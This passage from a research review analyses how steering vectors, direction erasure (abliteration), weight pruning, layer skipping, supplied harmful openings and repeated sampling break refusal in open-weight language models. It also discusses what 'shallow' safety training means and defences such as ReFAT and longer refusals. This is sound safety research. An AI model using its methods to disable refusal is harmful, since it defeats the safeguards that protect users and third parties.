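Because a correlation can't show that the overlap causes the damage, the researchers applied directional ablation to each steering vector rather than to the model's activations. This removed the overlap but left the model's own refusal signal in place. If the overlap caused all the damage, the edited vectors would no longer affect refusal, but in most models the effect shrank by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen 2.5 14B with a dictated opening, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

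A steering vector's overlap with the known refusal direction can predict the damage to refusal well and still cause only a small part of it. Suppose refusal depends equally on two directions, r and s, and researchers know only about r. Three trait vectors have these components along r and s: (−0.1, −0.4), (0.05, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). Their total pushes on refusal are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The component along r is always a fifth of the total, so it predicts the total perfectly. But removing that component from the first vector leaves a push of −0.4, 80% of the original.

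The researchers give this as the first of two reasons for the weak repair, and the earlier evidence for several refusal directions makes it plausible. Their other reason is that later layers can mix perpendicular directions and so may rebuild the missing component. Removing the overlap before the vector enters the model does not prevent this. Both reasons predict a partial repair, so we can't use the size of the repair to distinguish between them.

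Removing a vector's overlap with the refusal direction works much better when the overlap is large. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) examines vectors deliberately tampered with to weaken refusal. Their average cosine similarities with the refusal direction were between 0.22 and 0.59 in absolute value, and removing the overlap undid 82% of the increase in attack success on average. So the test can detect damage that runs mainly along the known refusal direction, but most of the damage from ordinary trait vectors apparently doesn't run along it.

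### Searching for the harmful component

Li and Kasneci looked for the component that does the damage instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. For each trait vector, they searched numerically for a direction whose removal would make refusal words as likely as they had been without steering. The search also had to preserve the trait's effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. These are the average attack success rates over three traits and seven test conditions:

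| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction undid 45% of the increase on Qwen 2.5 14B but about 13% to 15% on the other two models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. The repaired vectors kept, on average, between 88% and 113% of their effect on the trait. The repair also worked against three automated attacks that the search had not used. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that affects the trait.

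The experiment shows that a vector can be repaired, but it is weaker evidence about what was wrong with the vector, because removing a component can add refusal as well as remove damage. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1), the two don't overlap, but removing the steering vector's component along (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, 0.36), which points strongly towards refusal. Some of this probably happened in the Qwen models, because their attack success rates fell below the original rates, while a repair that only removed damage would have returned them to those rates. Li and Kasneci acknowledge that their search can strengthen refusal beyond its original level. The limit on new refusals kept this effect small for harmless requests, including ones that sound harmful, with refusals rising at most about 3 points above the unsteered rate.

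They also tried removing two, four or eight directions from one vector, with no clear advantage over removing one. This result is consistent with the idea that refusal depends on several directions. A vector's component within an eight-dimensional region is itself a single vector, so removing one well-chosen direction can always have the same effect as removing all eight. The comparison tests how well the search copes with more directions, and it can't be used to work out how many the model uses.

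The directions learned for different traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. The increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Trait vectors therefore seem to weaken refusal partly through a shared component, much of which lies outside the usual refusal direction. This supports the overlap explanation if overlap is defined to include all directions that matter for refusal.

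### What happens when the sign changes

If a vector weakens refusal because it points against a direction that refusal depends on, reversing the vector should strengthen refusal. A general disturbance to the model should weaken refusal whichever way the vector points. In the study of nine traits, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, which favours the overlap explanation.

Li and Kasneci's results for the Qwen models mostly agree. With the template that forbids refusal language, forward steering raised the attack success rate of Qwen 2.5 7B by 24.1 points, and reversed steering lowered it by 13.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, steering in either direction raised the rate. The increases were 26.5 points forward and 6.8 points reversed with the same template, and 14.3 and 12.7 with one automated attack.

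This is a reason to take general disturbance seriously for Llama, though the figures are averages over three traits. If steering toward one trait weakened refusal, and steering away from another did too, the average could rise in both directions. Decreases could not cancel the increases, because Llama's average attack success rate started at only 1.5%. Separate results for each trait would show whether this happened.

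### Random directions and general disturbance

Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions sometimes break refusal, which is much harder to explain by overlap. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√n in size. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. In the threshold example, a typical random vector at strength 10 would shift the score by only about 0.16. Lowering the score by 1 would take a cosine of −0.1, more than six times the typical size, which practically never happens by chance.

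Chance overlap could still explain the effect if the steering is stronger. At strength 40, the typical shift is about 0.6, and roughly one random vector in twenty would lower the score by 1 or more. Korznikov and colleagues steered fairly hard, since they set the strength in proportion to the average length of the model's activations. Some requests may also have small safety margins, which a weaker push could overcome. Under these conditions, chance overlap might produce a success rate of a few per cent.

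Chance overlap with the refusal direction does not seem to explain why unrelated vectors weaken refusal. If it did, the most harmful vectors should all point the same way along that direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that their 30 most harmful sparse autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Of the seven features they list individually, four have positive values and three negative, all between −0.022 and 0.024, which is close to what random directions would give. The feature that jailbroke the model on the most requests had a cosine similarity of 0.005.

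The pattern of broken requests also doesn't fit a single score. If three requests score 3, 2.5 and 2.2, any vector that lowers all scores enough to break the first must also break the other two. In the experiment, however, features that broke the most resistant categories were only slightly more likely than others to break the easier ones.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with the way the model builds up its refusal from layer to layer. They base this on their finding that random steering did the most damage in early and middle layers and far less in late ones. That pattern fits the other explanations too, because any change made late leaves the model less computation in which to reach a different answer. The comparison of layers also used only one harmful request and one model.

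The disturbance can't be a general collapse of the model's abilities, because accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by less than 1% at the strength used for the main survey of Llama 3.1 8B. If disturbance explains the loss of refusal, then refusal must be more fragile than the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU measures. However, MMLU only requires choosing a letter, so it may not detect some of the damage to the model's ability to write long answers.

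The models refused every harmful request before steering, so a random change in behaviour could only count as more compliance. If random steering disturbs a model without favouring either compliance or refusal, it should also make the model refuse some harmless requests that it used to answer. If it only ever reduced refusal, it would have to be acting on something more specific. Korznikov and colleagues measured compliance only with harmful requests, so their results don't show which of these happens.

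Combining random vectors tends to cancel whatever they don't have in common, so the finding that weak vectors combine into a stronger one suggests that the successful vectors shared a component that works against refusal, even though each contained only a little of it. The harmful features' near-zero overlap with the usual refusal direction suggests that this component, if the features have it too, lies mostly outside that direction.

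Steering vectors with low cosine similarity can still work through much the same mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared vectors for controlling refusal computed by three different methods, whose cosine similarities with one another were only 0.10 to 0.42. In two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, the paper traced which connections between parts of the model carried each vector's effect. The sets of connections overlapped by about 90%, and the set found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. A random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

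Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore work through nearly the same connections in the model. This weakens the inference that vectors with near-zero cosines affect refusal through general disturbance, but doesn't refute it. Cheng and colleagues designed all three of their vectors to change refusal, and even a cosine of 0.10 is several times what chance would produce in models of this size. Their results don't show whether a brand-identity feature with a cosine near zero uses the same connections.

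### Changes in the first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to the start of the response. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a response that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket is likely to answer the request. A vector that makes the apology less likely could therefore change the rest of the response.

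To test this, they measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each position in an answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the first and second versions of the model give to a token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the first version begins an answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the second uses each half the time, D is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the second version's probabilities were 88% and 12%, D would be about 0.002.

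For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the researchers measured the divergence D at each token of 125 harmful answers that another model had written to HarmBench requests. With both the compliance and JSON vectors, D was greatest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. It was especially large on harmful requests.

Some of this early peak would probably appear with any intervention. A model's next word is least predictable at the start of an answer. After twenty words of a harmful answer, the next word is fairly predictable, with or without steering. A fair test would compare these vectors with others of the same strength that don't weaken refusal. If those produced the same early peak, the peak would be weak evidence about safety. For the compliance vector, the peak also follows almost directly from the method, since Xiong and colleagues computed that vector by contrasting refusing and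 complying openings.

Li and Kasneci's repair is better evidence that the opening of a response matters. Their search for a repaired vector measured refusal only by the probability of refusal words in the first four tokens. When they then judged complete answers, attack success had fallen back to about its original level or lower. Restoring the opening was apparently enough to restore most refusals.

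Korznikov and colleagues observed answers that start with a disclaimer and then comply, which an explanation based only on the opening would not predict. Even where the opening decides the outcome, a full explanation must also account for why steering makes an apology less likely. The vector could overlap with a refusal direction, disturb the model more generally, or, in the case of the JSON vector, make an opening bracket more likely.

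### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering also makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. They showed that a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of activations in Llama 3 8B with high accuracy across its layers. They also plotted the activations from one late layer in two dimensions and drew a straight boundary between the two groups. Steering moved many harmful requests to the harmless side of the boundary, where 60.8% fell with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector.

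Xiong and colleagues made the plot with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. It keeps close neighbours close by distorting larger distances, so the distance between two groups in the plot may not reflect their distance in the model. Different settings can also produce a different arrangement. The boundary exists only in the plot, and a request that crosses it has not necessarily crossed any boundary that the model uses. The researchers describe the plot as qualitative and the boundary as illustrative.

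The comparison also uses steered harmful requests but unsteered harmless ones, so the steered points may have moved partly because they all contain the same added vector. The crossing rates also don't match the model's behaviour. They are almost equal for the two vectors, but the compliance vector made the same model answer nearly twice as many harmful requests as the JSON vector.

The researchers could instead have used their classifier, which works in the model's full activation space, to measure how far steering moves each request towards the harmless side. They could then have checked whether the requests that move furthest are the ones the model answers. This test would still have to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the two separately.

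### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would steer the same model on the same requests with trait vectors, a format vector and random vectors of equal length. At each layer after the steering, the researchers would reset the activations' component along every known refusal direction to its unsteered value and leave the rest of the disturbance in place. If the model refused again, the vectors must affect refusal through those directions, whether they overlapped with them from the start or later layers rebuilt the overlap. If it still complied, the vectors must affect refusal in some other way.

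Researchers could strengthen the test by also running the reverse intervention, copying only the change along the refusal directions into an unsteered model to see whether it begins to comply. They could separately test the role of the response's opening by steering only while the model writes its first few tokens, or only after them. Repeating all of these tests on harmless requests would show whether random vectors specifically weaken refusal or make it less reliable in both directions, so that the model complies with more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones.

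Two studies from 2026 include parts of this experiment. Li and Kasneci removed the harmful component from their vectors and measured the result, but their main tests used three trait vectors, and they removed the component only before adding the vectors to the model. Cheng and colleagues intervened in later layers, resetting all but a chosen set of connections to their unsteered values, but only with vectors designed to control refusal. Neither study applied its method to random directions, whose effects are the hardest for the overlap explanation to account for. Xiong and colleagues don't report how far their JSON vector overlaps with the refusal direction, although measuring it would take a single dot product at each layer they steered.

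## What it means to call safety training shallow

Many papers call safety training shallow, but they use the word for different findings. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, calls it "fundamentally shallow" because as few as ten harmful examples can undo it, it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, it depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons, and a single direction can control refusal. These are separate properties, so a model could, for instance, refuse through a single direction and still be able to stop halfway through a harmful answer.

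The table lists five claims people make when they call safety training "shallow", and the kind of measurement relevant to each. A base model is the model before fine-tuning.

| Claim | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer | How far the chat model's predictions differ from the base model's at each token |
| Refusal depends on few weights | Refusals and general ability after removing selected weights |
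| Refusal passes through few directions | Refusals after erasing directions from the activations |
| Harmful abilities remain behind the refusal | Harmful content the model produces once something bypasses refusal |
| The safety margin is small | The smallest disturbance that stops a refusal |

### The first few tokens of an answer

The best-known claim that safety training is shallow comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call it shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

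A small calculation shows why this could matter. If every harmful answer starts with a compliant opening, then

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the base model's two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, so it gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. Safety training could lower the first to 0.001 and leave the second alone. The model would then give a harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts and would pass almost any ordinary test. But if someone else wrote the opening, the model would continue it harmfully 80% of the time, just as the base model does.

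Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The chat versions began about 96% of their replies with one or two stock phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal. With the most effective phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, which made the base models look almost as safe as the chat versions.

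That result shows that a shortcut exists. To test whether safety training takes it, the researchers compared the predictions of each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later, but as with the steering vectors discussed earlier, any change to a model is likely to produce some early peak. In a more direct test, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give a harmful answer to 42.1% of requests when given the first five tokens, and to 57.0% when given forty.

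Fine-tuning attacks also work largely by changing the first few tokens of a response. Training the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the same examples raised the rate to only 4.6%. This is good evidence that the first tokens have a causal role, although someone who holds the weights has no reason to use that objective.

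Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the model is trained. People who write example answers don't write ones that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those reliably begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to a more general cause, a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. If so, supplied openings are only one of the weaknesses to expect.

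Changing the training material can make safety training less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests, with answers that could begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% before this training to 4.5% after it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also extended the effect further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. These results suggest that the few-token pattern is a common result of standard training and that developers can change it.

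The claim that safety training is shallow is also about what a model writes, which can differ from what its activations show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open a model's turn, inserted them partway through its answers, and read the activations there. The further into a harmful answer the markers came, the more clearly the activations separated harmful from harmless text. A model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even as its activations indicate more clearly that the text is harmful.

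The idea of shallow safety training is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentences that decided the outcome in their Llama model, which was trained on DeepSeek output, had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek output. They suggest that a model trained to imitate another's reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, findings from such models, which are popular in open research, may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a weak point at the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, a signal that predicts refusal dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, while better aligned models showed little or no drop.

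### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how much of a model they would have to remove to stop it refusing harmful requests. In Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they estimated separately how much setting each weight to zero would affect these refusals and the model's answers to harmless instructions. They then removed weights that mattered a great deal for refusals but were not among the most important for answering harmless instructions.

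Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. The researchers also split each weight matrix into simpler components, called ranks, and found that removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096, or about 2.5%, greatly increased the success rate.

These figures need careful reading, because Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked stock refusal phrases, even if it was nonsense. They guarded against this by checking accuracy on six standard tests, where the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.58 before the edit and stayed above 0.5 after it. That sounds like a mild loss. But three of the tests offer two options and the other three generally offer four, so guessing would score about

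(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.375

If accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.5, the model would lose about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The result for ranks is clearer. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model answered 71% of plainly worded harmful requests without a refusal phrase.

Removing the 3% is enough to break refusal, but refusal as a whole depends on much more of the model. The 3% excludes weights that also matter for harmless answers, and many of the weights that matter most for refusal seem to be among them. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing these shared ones, average accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing.

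A model can also lose its refusals through other parts. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 harmless examples, which raised the attack success rate to 94%. The rate was still 89% when they kept training from changing about two-thirds of the weights, chosen for their high safety scores. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

Later studies also found refusal concentrated in small parts of a model, though they disagree about which parts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Refusal transferred mainly with the small networks that process each token separately, especially those in the middle layers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds instead that safety relies too heavily on a few attention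 heads. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) tests the claim in its title, the most extreme of the three, on seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models.

These findings can all be true. If refusal requires several steps in sequence, disabling any one of them can stop it, and each study may have found a different step. The transplants also suggest that the parts depend on one another. Copying more blocks of weights didn't reliably produce more refusals, and some subsets worked better than the full set, which would be odd if each block held its own portion of refusal.

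### Few directions and a small margin

Earlier sections gave the evidence on directions. Since several directions can each switch refusal off, "few directions" is a safer description than "one direction".

A model's safety margin can be small even if its refusal mechanism is spread over every layer, because most harmful requests may still fall only just on the refusing side of the threshold. The evidence for small margins is mostly indirect. Weak and apparently unrelated steering vectors succeed, and the effects of steering and jailbreak prompts add up. Wei and colleagues' results also fit. Removing less than 1% of the weights severely weakened the model's safety under attack, but more had to be removed before it complied with plainly worded harmful requests.

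Repeated sampling gives another view of the margin. A model chooses each token partly at random, so a request that it almost always refuses can occasionally get through. If a harmful answer has a 1% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to 54.9% of their requests by varying the sampling settings. After the extra training on bad openings, they got harmful answers to 11.3%.

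These measurements don't give a single number for a model's margin. A request may be far from the threshold in one direction and close to it in another, and nobody can convert a percentage of removed weights into a number of attempts. Anyone who claims that a margin is small should specify the kind of disturbance.

### Abilities behind the refusal

A simple argument supports the claim that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. If a model writes accurate harmful instructions after someone erases a direction, the knowledge must already have been in the model, because erasure adds none. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) states as background that training only makes a model less likely to show the ability.

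Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for the hidden content inside Llama 2 13B Chat while it was still refusing. The model would have refused all their original requests, so they had another model reword these to sound less blatant. They tested Llama on 100 of the reworded requests, and it answered 39% without any intervention.

They then skipped some of the model's later layers for the first token of the reply, passing the activation from an earlier layer straight to the end of the model. If later layers add the refusal, skipping them should show what the model would have said otherwise. Skipping from the best single layer raised the answer rate only from 39% to 40%. But different layers worked for different requests, and 55% of requests got an answer when skipping from at least one of the layers. The researchers conclude that safety training creates local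 safeguards in particular layers and doesn't reduce harmful abilities throughout the model.

Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence for that conclusion. The 55% figure was measured with many attempts at each request and the 39% figure with one, so some of the rise may come from the extra attempts. The skip also affected only the first token, so the experiment may show again that the opening of a response matters and reveal little about what particular layers do.

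The scoring adds more doubt because a reply counted as an answer if it began to answer or merely showed willingness to, so the rates don't measure harmful content. Human raters agreed only moderately about which replies qualified, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording had also made about a tenth of the requests harmless. Later attacks better support the general claim that abilities remain, because judges examined whole answers for harmful content.

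### The argument from easy removal

The results on erasure suggest an argument that runs through much of this literature:

1. Erasing one direction removes refusal.
2. The model's other abilities mostly survive.
3. A behaviour that someone can remove in this way is a thin addition to an otherwise unchanged model.

Therefore, safety training is shallow.

The premises about erasure and its side effects are roughly true of chat models from 2023 and 2024, but less true of reasoning models. The conclusion depends on the premise about thin additions, which is not an experimental result.

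One objection is that the result of a complex judgement can pass through a narrow channel. A building may have hundreds of smoke detectors and complex rules for combining their signals, but only one cable to the siren. Cutting the cable silences the alarm and leaves the rest of the building intact, but shows nothing about how good the detectors are. A model might likewise consider many things and pass the result along one direction in its activations.

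There is some evidence that a model's judgement of a request involves more than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that a model's idea of its user also affects whether it answers. Subtracting a vector for a selfish user raised the answer rate from 39% to 52%, and the model then described the motives behind harmful requests more charitably. However, that vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with their refusal vector, so it may have worked largely as another refusal vector. If so, the result is poor evidence that the judgement involves anything more than refusal.

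A defender of the argument can reply that the judgement is simple. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested this by switching off the attention heads that mattered most for reasoning. The model became worse at reasoning, but classifiers using its activations could still separate safe from unsafe material. The paper concludes that refusal doesn't depend on deep reasoning, which is plausible for the blatantly harmful requests that dominate most benchmarks. But it also reports that the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, and an easy task can survive damage that ruins a hard one even if both depend on the same attention heads. Requests whose harm depends on context would be a better test.

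The objection matters less to an attacker, since anyone who can remove refusal has no need to care how many mechanisms detect harm. But it does mean that the ease of removing refusal doesn't show that the model represents harm in a simple way.

Models may also have some tendency to refuse before safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that three base models, with no safety training, already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. It also reports that each model contained a set of components, with less than 1% of the parameters, that refused every harmful request in the test when run alone. That result would be less impressive if the components also refused harmless requests, so it should be compared with their refusal rate on those. The base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their training text. Safety training seems to have strengthened a tendency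 that was already partly there rather than added a new one, which makes the change it contributes look even smaller.

The claim that the rest of the model is "otherwise unchanged" is just as uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence is compatible with fine-tuning altering refusal more readily than knowledge and reasoning, but doesn't show that fine-tuning changes only style or that the core circuits for reasoning always stay the same. Similar test scores before and after erasure can't settle this, because they compare two versions of the fine-tuned model rather than comparing it with the base model.

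The argument also lacks a comparison with other trained behaviours. Chat models also learn to answer in the user's language, follow a format and keep a polite tone. If erasing one direction could make a model stop answering in French while leaving its other abilities intact, most people would conclude that models tend to represent such choices along a few directions, not that the model's French was a thin addition. A fair test would erase several trained behaviours by the same method and compare how completely each disappears and what else the model loses.

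Some existing results suggest that refusal isn't unusually easy to remove. Qi and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who found that on tasks unrelated to safety, the differences between fine-tuned and base models fade as an answer gets longer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, steering had less effect on refusal than on behaviours such as hallucination and corrigibility. If this holds for erasure too, then fine-tuned behaviours in general are easy to remove, and there is no special reason to call safety training shallow. People would still have most reason to attack refusal, so the same fragility would do more damage there.

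The conclusion is also broader than its premises, which concern only refusal. Safety training is meant to produce other things as well, such as honesty and stable values. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly argues that studies locating refusal in particular components suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Llama 3 70B's TruthfulQA score fell little after the refusal direction was erased, so most of the model's resistance to common misconceptions doesn't seem to depend on that direction. This is weak evidence that honesty is more deeply rooted, since honesty may have its own direction that is just as easy to erase.

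Finally, a model that no longer refuses doesn't necessarily give competent help. This is a serious problem for the figures from Wei and colleagues, who counted missing apologies, and from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who counted willingness. It is less serious for erasure, which researchers also tested with judges that looked at the content of the answers. The premise that erasure removes refusal holds despite this objection, but how dangerous the resulting model is depends on the model's existing knowledge.

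Together, the objections narrow the argument's conclusion. The argument is much better evidence that someone with the weights can disable refusal with little effort than that safety training changed only a small part of the model.

### Shallow in one sense and deep in another

Even that narrower conclusion covers only one of the five claims. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the depth of safety training may have more than one dimension, and a later experiment shows this clearly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B and attacked each in two ways, by erasing a refusal direction and by supplying a harmful opening. One version learned to recover from harmful openings, much as in Qi and colleagues' method. Another learned to refuse while the researchers erased the refusal direction at random points in its computation. A third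 had both kinds of training. These are the attack success rates:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Direction erased | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained on harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Trained under random erasure | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Trained on both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The version trained on harmful openings could refuse well into an answer, but still depended heavily on one direction. The version trained under random erasure no longer depended on that direction, but a few words could prevent its refusals as easily as the original model's. Calling either version's safety training simply deep or shallow would hide which kind of attack it is vulnerable to. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, although the third row of the table comes from a single model.

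A model's resistance can also depend on which direction the tester erases. Xie and colleagues tested another defence, which trains a model to suppress activations associated with harmful content. Erasing the direction they computed from the defended Llama 3 model gave a success rate of 1.2%, but erasing the one from the original chat model gave 48.0%. A tester who tried only the first direction would have thought that the defended model hardly depended on a refusal direction. The 0.0% in the table is less likely to be misleading in this way, since erasing the original model's direction there gave only 0.2%, but some other direction might still work.

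A similar split appears in GPT-OSS-20B, although nobody trained it to show one. Its refusals form gradually as it reasons, but erasing one direction in its activations still weakens them.

Depth may not be the right goal in every sense. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes spreading safety over many heads, so that disabling a few no longer defeats it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead concentrates safety in one explicit decision about the request, which the model is trained to write down before it replies. The paper reports that this decision controls what follows, and that repeated sampling, which often gets past shallow training, no longer works. For a hosted model, one well-trained decision may be an advantage, because the developer knows exactly what to strengthen and monitor. However, someone who holds the weights can overwrite the decision. According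 to the paper, training also strengthened the reply that follows, but a single point of control is still an obvious place to attack.

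## Protecting refusal when the weights are public

A developer can't filter or recall downloaded copies of a model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Some defences are meant to keep the model refusing after someone alters it. Others are meant to leave the model without dangerous abilities in case someone removes its refusal.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, points out that any defence added to a finished model helps only if the developer adds it before the first release. Otherwise, an attacker can simply use the original weights. Researchers mostly test defences on models that are already public, so their experiments show what might protect future models but do not protect existing ones.

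### Training without the refusal direction

A model that relies on one direction to refuse might learn to refuse without it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. During part of the training, they removed the refusal direction from the activations, so the models had to refuse based on other signs of harm. Training changes the direction, so they recomputed it every few steps. They also included harmless conversations to preserve the models' answers to ordinary requests. Xie and colleagues' training under random erasure uses much the same idea.

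Yu and colleagues expected their method, ReFAT, to help against jailbreak prompts too. Four kinds of jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction in the three models they tested, much as one adversarial suffix had in Arditi and colleagues' smallest model. When Yu and colleagues reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This result is much better evidence that jailbreak prompts act through the refusal direction than the original correlation was.

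These are the attack success rates when the researchers erased the refusal direction:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column is for models trained on the same examples with the direction left in place. More refusal training can help by itself, as it did for Gemma, but removing the direction during training added a large further gain in all three models.

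The side effects were small. Llama's score on a test of conversation quality fell from 7.24 to 6.98, and ordinary refusal training lowered it slightly more. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 92.4%, and ordinary refusal training had the same effect. Some adversarial suffixes still worked, particularly ones that made the model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

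*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a related method called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. "Abliteration" is the popular name for permanently erasing the refusal direction from the weights. At each training step, ART makes an edited copy of the model, then changes the model so that the copy becomes less likely to write harmful answers. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the attack success rate after abliteration from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

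### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to erase because most refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 harmless examples, without writing a new training objective.

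After erasure, the original models refused only 14% to 21% of 550 harmful questions, while the retrained models still refused 91% to 97%. Retraining lowered the models' MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Erasure then did more damage to the retrained models than to the originals. After erasure, for example, the retrained Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on MMLU, compared with 46.8% for the original, and 11% of its answers were incoherent. This damage affects the attacker, who ends up with a worse model. Even if the judge counted every incoherent answer as a refusal, the retrained Llama still coherently refused about 82% of the questions.

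The experiment doesn't show whether the refusals' length and explanations made the difference. It mainly compares retrained models with untouched ones, so the retrained models were also trained on thousands of extra refusals. Gemma's results in Yu and colleagues' work show that extra refusals alone can matter. A fair control would train models on the same harmful requests with short refusals. The three models tested also had at most 7 billion parameters each.

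### Hiding the direction from the attacker

An attacker can compute the refusal direction from average activations only if harmful and harmless requests have different averages. Several defences from 2026 try to disrupt that calculation while leaving refusal intact.

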